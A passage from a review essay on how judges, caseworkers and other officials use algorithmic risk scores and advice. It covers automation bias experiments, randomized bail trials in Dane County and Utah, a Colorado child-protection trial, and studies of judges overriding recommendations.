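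Officials can reasonably trust advice more when it matches their own judgment. Suppose an officer picks the right place 70% of the time and the system 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are both right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right about 63% of the time, so the officer should trust it less but still follow it. If officers reject the advice whenever they disagree with it, it can never change their decisions.

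The officer's mistakes and the system's may also be related, for example if the system learned from records of where officers looked in the past. Agreement between them is then much weaker evidence that they are right, although it may reassure the officer just as much. *'Just like I thought'* concludes that officers can correct faulty advice but will probably miss errors that match their own biases. They may also resist a fairer system, because its advice would differ from what they are used to.

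In a larger study of discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, working mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair system or a biased one. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), they were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. An earlier EU Policy Lab account (2024) said that participants largely ignored the advice. These statements can both be true, since people can follow two systems equally often without following either very much. The advice still had some influence, because gender bias was lower with the fair system.

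This is evidence against relying on human reviewers to stop discrimination, because reviewers who filtered it out would follow the biased system less often than the fair one. The participants' own biases also still affected decisions when the system was fair. The participants were not officials, but public bodies make similar hiring decisions.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

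Unlike the school board task, identifying an aircraft has a right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then identified the aircraft, and participants could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

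Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the source of the advice had been extensively tested, they switched most often for the human analyst, but when it was still in testing, they switched more often for the algorithm. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after algorithmic advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

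Horowitz and Kahn focused on what people already knew about AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of switching after algorithmic advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% and then fell to 16% at the top. They read this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and more balanced use among those who know a lot.

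The switching rate doesn't fully support that reading, because it counts both good and bad changes. The fall from 25% to 16% might reflect better judgement or stubbornness. One result supports better judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, the accuracy of their use of algorithmic advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But few people scored at the top of the index, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

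Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured automation bias by how often participants switched to the wrong answer when the algorithm was wrong, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer. The estimated chance of switching was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for these members of the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

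The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from almost anyone. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in that the public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, whereas the cadets came from one institution and answered in 2025, after AI tools had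 become much more common. The cadets may also have tried harder because they expect to make such decisions in combat. Training cadets chosen at random and comparing them with untrained classmates would show whether training is the cause.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and call this algorithm aversion. The figures probably exaggerate the aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and algorithmic advice in 44% of rounds, about 519 rounds should have had such advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice should have been correct in about half of these, or 258, and the analysis counts 229 as rejections. But if cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, their first answer would have been wrong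 in only about 60 of the 258. Many of the "rejections" must therefore be cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. The finding on wrong advice does not have this problem, because switching to a wrong answer is clearly an error.

### Why other laboratories find more automation bias

The Dutch results differ from those of experiments in aviation and healthcare, which have repeatedly found people following automated advice even when other evidence contradicted it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and medical staff are used to reliable automation, whereas most of their own participants had little experience of algorithms in government or had heard about their failures. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, supports this explanation. It found that people made more automation bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems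 whose accuracy varied. If experience is the reason, officials may defer more to a good system after using it for years.

Familiarity can't be the full explanation, because people sometimes ignore an algorithm even after learning that it is accurate. In a bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also describe, laypeople did not significantly change their predictions in response to an algorithm's, even when they received feedback showing that it was accurate or had incentives to predict correctly.

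The layout of the tasks may matter as much if people defer to algorithms mainly because their attention is divided, as Parasuraman and Manzey argued. In the school board experiments, the contradictory evidence appeared beside the score in a table of three teachers, and participants had nothing else to do, so they could hardly miss it. A caseworker may have to open several documents to find the same contradiction. The Dutch experiments therefore test whether people defer to an algorithm after seeing evidence against it, but not whether they look for that evidence, which is where the attention theory predicts most of the problems.

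The aircraft experiment put participants under more pressure, and members of the public did accept wrong advice fairly often. This fits the attention theory but supports it only weakly, because the two tasks differ in so many other ways. A more direct test would use one set of case files and vary only how much participants must read to find the contradiction.

### Workload, repetition and consequences

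Experiments with invented cases usually don't reproduce the backlog that officials face at work. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the whole survey, including the questions about themselves, and no phone calls interrupted them. *'Just like I thought'* notes that police officers often work in small teams and have to decide quickly. Either condition could change how they use advice. Heavy workloads would probably make officials check advice less than these participants did. But officials may take a real case more seriously than a survey, so the experiments could either overstate or understate how much officials check.

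Participants also have little chance to learn how good the advice is. They made a single decision in the Dutch school experiments and ten in the aircraft experiment, but there the advice was wrong about half the time, far more often than any agency would tolerate. Neither design can reproduce the rare errors and lost practice that concerned Bainbridge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for experiments with repeated decisions to see whether trust in the algorithm grows. A few more rounds would help answer that question but would not show the loss of skill.

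The Dutch and American experiments also tested a narrow range of advice: scores, predicted escape routes and aircraft identifications, all of which participants could take in at a glance. Participants never had to check a long draft or summary from a language model, where the mistake may be an omission.

In a vignette experiment, no teacher loses her job because of a participant's decision, and no supervisor asks the participant to justify overriding a score of 4. The extra penalty for going against a recommendation, which is central to McLaughlin and Spiess's model, is therefore close to zero in these experiments. Participants also lose nothing by being fair, which is one reason vignette studies often fail to detect discrimination that exists in practice.

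The experiments also leave out office rules. *'Just like I thought'* cites research on Dutch and German police forces that used similar predictive policing systems. Dutch officers treated theirs as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from the recommendations. Two officers with the same opinion of the advice could therefore act differently if only one is allowed to ignore it.

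## Field trials of risk scores with judges and caseworkers

Researchers have run field trials of risk scores in bail courts in Wisconsin and Utah and in a child-protection agency in Colorado. Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments, the judges and caseworkers worked under their usual pressures, and a bad decision could harm someone.

### The Public Safety Assessment

Both bail trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula with nine inputs: the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates. It leaves out race and sex. Its developers used past cases to set the weight of each input. The formula produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. Dozens of American jurisdictions give these scores to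 judges. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the formula's development, also helped fund the research on both trials.

The Decision Making Framework is each jurisdiction's own rule for turning the scores into a recommendation, so a trial of the assessment tests the local rule as well as the formula. Dane County's rule had four possible recommendations, ranging from release on a signature to cash bail with the strictest conditions. The researchers grouped these into two categories, signature and cash. The Dane County trial also tested the summary of the criminal record that came on the same printout.

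### The Dane County trial

A court clerk in Dane County numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the printout only if the number was even. Imai and colleagues explain that only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the first year, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

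Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Studies that report only agreement can overstate a recommendation's influence, because this judge's decisions usually matched it even when the judge hadn't seen it.

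The judge required cash in about 25% of cases both with and without the printout, because two changes offset each other. When the recommendation was cash, the share of people who had to pay rose from 43% to 52% with the printout. When the recommendation was a signature, that share fell from 15% to 11%. The judge's decisions therefore matched the county's rule slightly more often. Whether that reduced mistakes depends on how those people would have behaved.

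### Getting round the selective labels problem

Because of the selective labels problem, we can't see which demands for cash were needless, but the earlier formula for the misclassification rate can be rewritten to use only counts of released people. As before, *D* = 1 if the judge requires cash, and *Y* = 1 if the person would miss court, or do something else bad, after release on a signature.

Everyone with *Y* = 0 either goes free on a signature or has to pay, so

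P(*Y* = 0, *D* = 1) = P(*Y* = 0) − P(*Y* = 0, *D* = 0).

Put this into the misclassification rate, and it becomes

P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 0) − P(*Y* = 0, *D* = 0) + P(*Y* = 0).

Court records supply the first two terms, because both concern people whom the judge released. As in the earlier version, the unknown last term should be the same in both groups, so it cancels:

change in misclassification = [P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 0) − P(*Y* = 0, *D* = 0)] with advice − [P(*Y* = 1, *D* = 0) − P(*Y* = 0, *D* = 0)] without advice.

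Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group.

| Invented numbers | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, missed court | 140 | 130 |
| Released, came to court | 560 | 590 |
| Had to pay cash | 300 | 280 |

Without advice, the bracket is (140 − 560) / 1,000, or −0.42. With advice, it is (130 − 590) / 1,000, or −0.46. The advice reduced mistakes by 4 percentage points, or 40 cases in 1,000. In 10 of those cases, the judge no longer released someone who would have missed court, and in the other 30, someone who would have come to court no longer had to pay.

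The judge made 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 people with advice than without it, regardless of how many would have come to court after release, a number nobody can observe. If 750 of every 1,000 would have come, the judge made 330 mistakes without advice and 290 with it. If only 700 would have come, the figures are 280 and 240.

### What the Dane County data can rule out

Imai and colleagues published the counts needed to repeat this calculation for the real trial, which had 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. The last column shows the change in mistakes in percentage points, with an approximate 95% margin of error.

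| Outcome | Released and it happened (without / with) | Released and it did not (without / with) | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 218 / 221 | 487 / 484 | +0.8 (± 7) |
| New crime | 211 / 202 | 494 / 503 | −1.7 (± 7) |
| New violent crime | 36 / 44 | 669 / 661 | +2.0 (± 5) |

All three changes are well within the margin of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a method that also adjusts for background facts such as age and criminal history. They used an updated version of the data, in which 18% of people missed a court date, compared with about 29% in the first version. They call their results an illustration of the method, not the trial's final findings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final findings.

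Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. The estimates rule out a dramatic change in misclassification, but probably not a smaller one that would still be useful. The printout brought only about 5.6 decisions in 100 into line with the recommendation. If three-quarters of those changes were improvements and a quarter were new mistakes, which would be a good result for a simple formula, mistakes would fall by 2.8 points, well inside a margin of 7. A trial would need roughly 13,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size with a simple comparison. The finding that misclassification did not measurably change is therefore weak evidence that the printout was useless.

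Results for smaller groups are weaker still. The first analysis found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. It found no substantial effect on racial differences. Only 400 of the arrested people were women. The judge released 79% of women on a signature when there was no printout and 84% when there was one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

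The method also simplifies what a bail decision does. Some people given cash bail pay it and go home the same day, while some who only have to sign for their release stay in jail because immigration officers or another court want to hold them. The analysis also ignores other conditions, such as drug testing and monitoring, which the printout could have influenced.

### The recommendation without the judge

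No court let the formula decide alone, but the trial gives some idea of how it would have done. Comparing the judge with the county's rule depends only on the cases where they disagreed. In the group without the printout, the judge released 195 people on a signature when the rule recommended cash. Records show how those people behaved, so researchers can count how many would have paid needlessly under the rule. The judge also required cash from 89 people for whom the rule recommended a signature, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released that way. The best case for the rule assumes that all of them would have behaved well, and the worst case assumes that none would. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by also using the group with the printout, in which the judge released some similar people.

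Even with that uncertainty, the rule would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. For new violent crime, it would also have made more mistakes overall. For missed court dates, the judge is reliably better only if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the rule was reliably better.

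This result reflects the county's cut-offs as much as the formula's predictions. The rule recommended cash in about 36% of cases, and the judge required it in 25%. Only about 5% of the arrested people committed a new violent crime, so almost any rule that recommends cash more often will make more mistakes on that measure. A county that used the same scores with higher cut-offs might get a different result.

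Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, a freely available language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. They then found that the best rule was to show the judge the printout only when the flag for violence was on and the other two scores were fairly high. This would have reduced mistakes about new crime by about 1 percentage point.

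### The Utah trial

In four Utah counties, judges made the first decision about bail from an electronic file, without a hearing. The file held the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, nearly always from the arresting officer. The judge could also search for criminal records online. For a randomly chosen group of defendants, the judge also saw the assessment. Imai, Shin and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests from this trial in *Triage Score* (2026), about five times as many as in the Dane County analyses. The trial does not include people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

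The table compares the two trials. "Release" means a promise to return with no cash bail. Figures are percentages of all cases in each group. The second row for Utah was calculated by subtraction.

| | Dane, no score | Dane, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released, as recommended | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Judge required cash, release not recommended | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
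| Judge released against the recommendation | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Judge required cash against the recommendation | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |

Utah's judges were far harsher than the recommendations. Without the score, they required cash bail in about 80% of the cases where the rule favoured release. With the score, they still did so in about 72%. As a share of all cases, such decisions fell from 52.7% to 46.1%.

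Agreement rose from 42% to 48%, close to the rise in Dane County. But in Utah nearly all of the change was towards release, and the share of people released rose from 18.3% to 23.6%. So the same formula can make one court more lenient and leave another's overall severity unchanged, depending on the local rule and how strict the judges already are.

The published rearrest rates let us apply the earlier formula here too. In every 1,000 cases, judges who saw the score released about 53 more people. About 8 more released people were arrested for a new crime within two years, and about 45 more were not. Mistakes therefore fell by about 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Rearrests among all defendants, including those who got cash bail, did not measurably change. The drop in mistakes looks like a real improvement, and unlike the Dane County result, it is too large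 to put down to chance.

The improvement counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a new crime by someone the judge released is more than about five times as bad as a needless demand for cash, the extra releases did more harm than good. The improvement may also have come from leniency rather than better judgement about whom to release. About 16% of the extra people released were arrested again, close to the rate among all defendants, though anything from 4% to 28% would fit the data. An instruction to release five more people in every hundred might therefore have reduced mistakes as much as the score did.

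### A risk score does not show whether intervening helps

Imai and colleagues used the Utah data mainly to argue that the usual way of judging these tools asks the wrong question. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing. To decide whether to require cash, the judge also needs to know what will happen if cash is required. They divide defendants into four types:

- Safe: no new arrest, whatever the judge decides.
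- Preventable: a new arrest only if the judge releases them without cash.
- Backlash: a new arrest only if the judge requires cash.
- Hopeless: a new arrest whatever the judge decides.

The preventable and hopeless types appear equally dangerous on a risk score, although cash bail prevents a crime only for the preventable type. The backlash type is possible because someone can lose a job after a few weeks in jail, and raising bail money can strain a family.

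Let *p*₀ be the chance of a new arrest after release and *p*₁ the chance after cash bail. Suppose a new crime does one unit of harm and cash bail itself does *c* units. Cash bail is then worthwhile if

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *c*.

The left side equals the chance that the person is preventable minus the chance that they are a backlash case, since the safe and hopeless types cancel out. Suppose *c* = 0.1, and one defendant has a 60% risk if released and 55% with cash bail, while another has a 30% risk if released and 5% with cash bail. A risk score ranks the first defendant higher, but cash bail is worthwhile only for the second, because only their risk falls by more than *c*.

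A triage score would estimate the probability of each type, so that a court could weigh all the consequences of each choice, as well as regret, the extra harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well anyway. Nobody can observe both what a person did after release and what they would have done after cash bail. Imai and colleagues therefore assume that the value of a decision is the sum of separate values for each possible outcome, with no extra value for particular combinations. They propose the framework but did not build a triage score for any court.

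Estimating *p*₁ is harder than comparing the two groups in a trial, because the trial randomized which cases came with a score, not who got cash bail. Researchers have to compare people who got cash bail with similar people who did not, which works only if they know about everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later conduct. In Dane County, a defence lawyer's spoken remarks could have influenced the decision without being recorded in the data. In Utah there was no hearing, and the researchers obtained the files, including the officers' statements, which they converted into numbers with a language model. The assumption is more believable there, though a judge who remembered a defendant from an earlier case would still violate it.

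Whether decisions were better with or without the assessment depended on the values the researchers chose. Decisions with the assessment were better over a wider range of values when cash bail counted as more harmful, as one would expect of advice that made judges more lenient. Adding a little regret about needless jailing also favoured the assessment. Adding more had less effect, because in their set-up it also raised the penalty for releasing people whose crimes cash bail would have prevented. For many combinations of values, the researchers could not tell from the data which decisions were better. Anyone who claims that the assessment improves bail decisions therefore also needs to say how harmful they think cash bail is.

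### A child-protection trial in Colorado

A score can also help officials without making them agree with it more. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; analysis revised February 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county that covered 4,681 children and about 170 child-protection workers. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the workers could see a risk score only for randomly selected families.

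Like Allegheny County's, the score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from the home, in this case within two years. A score of 15 means a risk of about 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. Its accuracy is 0.76, compared with 0.73 on the same scale for the best of the pretrial tools described earlier. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection, and it doesn't use the new allegation.

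Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. One worker read out the allegation, another (usually the supervisor) then looked up the score if it was available, and the team had to agree on what to do. Workers did not have to consult or follow the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Their training included examples where the score should not determine the decision. Under state law, a clear allegation of sexual abuse gets an investigation even if the child has no history, while a new allegation that falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect does not, even if the child has a long history and a high score.

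Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records from across the state. This avoids the selective labels problem, because hospitals record injuries to children whether or not anyone investigated the family. It also means the study tested whether children were better off when workers had the score, rather than whether each decision was right.

In the main results, injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose families had been assigned to the score. An index of six kinds of hospital visit that may point to abuse or neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children. For comparison, children whom the authorities placed in foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse on this index than the other children. Workers investigated about 30% of families with or without the score, so the improvement came from investigating different families rather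 than more of them.

The statistical evidence for this improvement is fairly thin. If the score had no effect, a difference in the index at least this large would occur by chance 4.6% of the time, just under the usual 5% limit. Before the trial, Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit but not how to combine them. The score also reduced the share of children in the worst 1% of the index by 60%. A difference that large is much less likely to occur by chance, but they had not planned that comparison in advance, and it concerns fewer than 50 children. Repeating the trial elsewhere would be a better test of whether the benefit is real than any further analysis of the same children.

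Workers with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often. According to notes of their discussions, teams with the score talked more about facts it leaves out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases and in those where workers had said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history from the recorded facts (*X* in the earlier framework), so they could concentrate on the new allegation and the further facts (*U*).

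The Colorado score predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home, but an investigation helps only if it changes what happens to the child. Workers may have used the family's history to judge whether a visit would make a difference. If so, a study that measured only whether they followed high scores would have found no effect and missed the benefit.

Grimon and Mills estimate that workers who had the score did better than they would have under a rule requiring them to investigate every high-scoring child. That would count against mandatory thresholds like Allegheny County's. But no families were assigned to such a rule, so the estimate relies on statistical modelling and is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups.

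The trial showed no sign that the score made treatment of disadvantaged children less equal. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large when workers had the score, although none of these changes was statistically significant. These workers also investigated fewer black children with low scores, who had previously faced far more investigations than other low-scoring children. Only about 170 children in the trial were black, so Grimon and Mills treat that finding cautiously.

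### Few decision-makers and old tools

Grimon and Mills point out that the Dane County study evaluated only one judge. More cases would give a more precise estimate of how that judge responds to the printout, but would not show how other judges would respond. Twenty judges with a hundred cases each would be more informative about judges in general than one judge with two thousand. The Utah trial is less limited in this respect because it covered four counties. The Colorado trial involved many workers, but all worked for one agency and decided in groups, so its results may not apply to a caseworker who reads a score alone.

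Sample size is a problem for trials in child protection too. Grimon and Mills describe a similar trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which found slightly shorter discussions but had too little data to detect effects on children. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which also assigned the score to teams on particular days, so a family reported again could move from the group without the score to the group with it. This made the groups harder to compare. In the Colorado trial, families stayed in the same group throughout.

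When a trial shows a judge the formula's inputs and results in half of all cases, the judge may start to apply its logic to the other half. The difference between the groups would then understate the tool's effect. The analyses of the bail trials use only first arrests to reduce this problem. This removes the influence of a defendant's own earlier cases, but the judge can still learn from other defendants' cases. These trials also can't show the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, because officials stay in practice by deciding many cases without help. To measure that loss, a court would have to give some judges the score in every case for several years and others none.

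The tools are also old and simple. A clerk could work out the Public Safety Assessment by hand, and the Colorado model is a standard statistical formula that its developers fitted to reports from 2010 to 2014. When a tool is only moderately accurate, officials have good reason to disagree with it often, and it can improve their decisions only so much. A much more accurate system could bring larger benefits, but each rejection of its advice would also be more likely to be a mistake. A system that drafts text or answers questions about a case would change the task more than a better score would. The trial with Pakistani judges, discussed later, tests that kind of help more directly.

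## Records of systems in use: who overrides, and with what result

Courts and agencies keep records of far more decisions than any field trial could cover, and some of those records come from officials who have worked with a risk score for years. But the cases that came with a score were not chosen at random, so researchers look for accidents in how an office works that make the choice nearly random.

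If a duty rota determines which judge hears a case, every judge sees much the same mix of defendants over time, so differences in results probably come from the judges. Two defendants on either side of a cut-off score may be nearly alike, but the judge gets opposite recommendations for them. A sudden change in decisions at the cut-off shows the effect of the recommendation, though only for people close to that score. Software faults occasionally put wrong scores on officials' screens, and researchers can then see whether officials follow the errors.

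Comparing decisions before and after an office adopts a tool is the easiest method but also the weakest, because laws, staff and caseloads change too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly less reoffending (0.85). Taken at face value, the first figure would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

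### What judges get wrong without a model

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared bail judges' decisions with those of a statistical model that the judges never saw. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again, so they had few other legitimate reasons to jail a low-risk defendant. Nobody knew how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. But cases were assigned to judges at random, so lenient judges had released many people of the kind that strict judges jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues used this in their comparison. They also tried a range of assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

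In simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing a court date. Both figures are for a court that always follows the model.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges were most likely to release a high-risk defendant when the current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A judge who wants to jail ten more people in every hundred should pick the ten riskiest of those who would otherwise go free, but strict judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk.

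Rambachan later analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want to achieve. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Results clearly improved if a model decided only the cases where judges err systematically, but if it decided every case, whether they improved depended on how bad each kind of error is considered to be.

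### The overrides of 62 bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who did have a score. The 62 judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. They saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A 6 for new arrest produced a recommendation to detain, and about 16% of cases received one. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

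To keep disagreements about risk apart from differences in severity, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

*M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate),

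where *M* is the share of released people who miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but draws the line elsewhere, gets zero. A positive result means that the judge chose worse than the scores would have.

The second term includes some people whom the judges detained, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100%, where everyone's behaviour would be observed. This should work well in a city where many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants, because the line does not have to go far beyond the data.

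Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure they kept in the journal version. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 more incidents a year. They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

The comparison with the algorithm is much firmer than the comparison with chance. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6.1 and a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 100%, while the 69% figure has a standard error of 14.1 and an interval from about 41% to 97%. The comparison with chance depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. If both figures are right, the defendants in jail were less likely to commit misconduct if released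 than those the judges let out. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1.0, so the difference could easily be noise. Releasing everyone would also have led to slightly more incidents in total, about 14.7 per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free.

Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges who seemed to do badly might have been pursuing some other aim. They counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, or only new violent crimes, and they also weighted each incident by its cost to society. The results were similar each time, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm on the cost-weighted measure.

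In Dane County, by contrast, the local rule would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. The two findings are compatible because the Dane County comparison kept the county's cut-offs, which were harsher than the judge's decisions, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to match each judge. A judge can be worse than a formula at ranking people by risk and still cause fewer needless detentions than a harsh rule based on that formula.

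The judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything beyond the file. They usually decided from the printed report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended. Judges who hear a proper argument from both sides may have better reasons to override.

### What the better judges notice

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. They seem to differ from the other judges in their use of facts that the algorithm lacked (*U* in the earlier framework).

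Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges add anything useful to the recorded facts by training a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so whatever they added was useful. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests they mostly added noise. Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that a model of the judges outperformed the judges may therefore hold for most judges but not for the best ones.

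The printed report contained some of this extra information, including warnings from a pretrial officer, such as a perceived threat to a victim. The weaker judges gave too little weight to these warnings and too much to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. That arrest was no evidence about the next defendant, and the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

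In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when deciding whether to require cash bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling instead of cash bail more often. They may therefore succeed partly by choosing conditions that help defendants stay out of trouble, as well as by predicting which defendants will.

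These contrasts are suggestive at best, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the better group unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so that group must include some judges who don't beat the algorithm. Skill seems to last, though, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise).

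A court could not easily pick out the better judges by their backgrounds. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that was the only significant result among eight characteristics. Even if none of the eight mattered, the chance of finding at least one such result would be about one in three.

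### Recommendations as protection from blame

The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation in this city changed from release to detain. The judges clearly paid attention to the recommendation, but it is less clear whether they treated it as information about the defendant or as protection from blame.

A natural experiment in Kentucky helps to separate the two. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes, which is the personal consequence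 at the centre of McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Another possibility is that judges learn from a recommendation how much risk the court system is prepared to accept. That would also be new information, but about policy rather than the defendant.

Elections help test the first explanation because they make a controversial release riskier for judges without changing what judges know about defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

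Racial gaps can also widen when some judges follow the advice more than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a working paper by Albright, which found that judges in whiter Kentucky counties followed the tool more. If the advice is mostly lenient, white defendants as a group will gain more from it, even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing, mainly so that judges would send fewer low-risk people to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

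The judges did take some account of the scores. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. Use of the tool did not reduce the total amount of punishment, and they found no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending.

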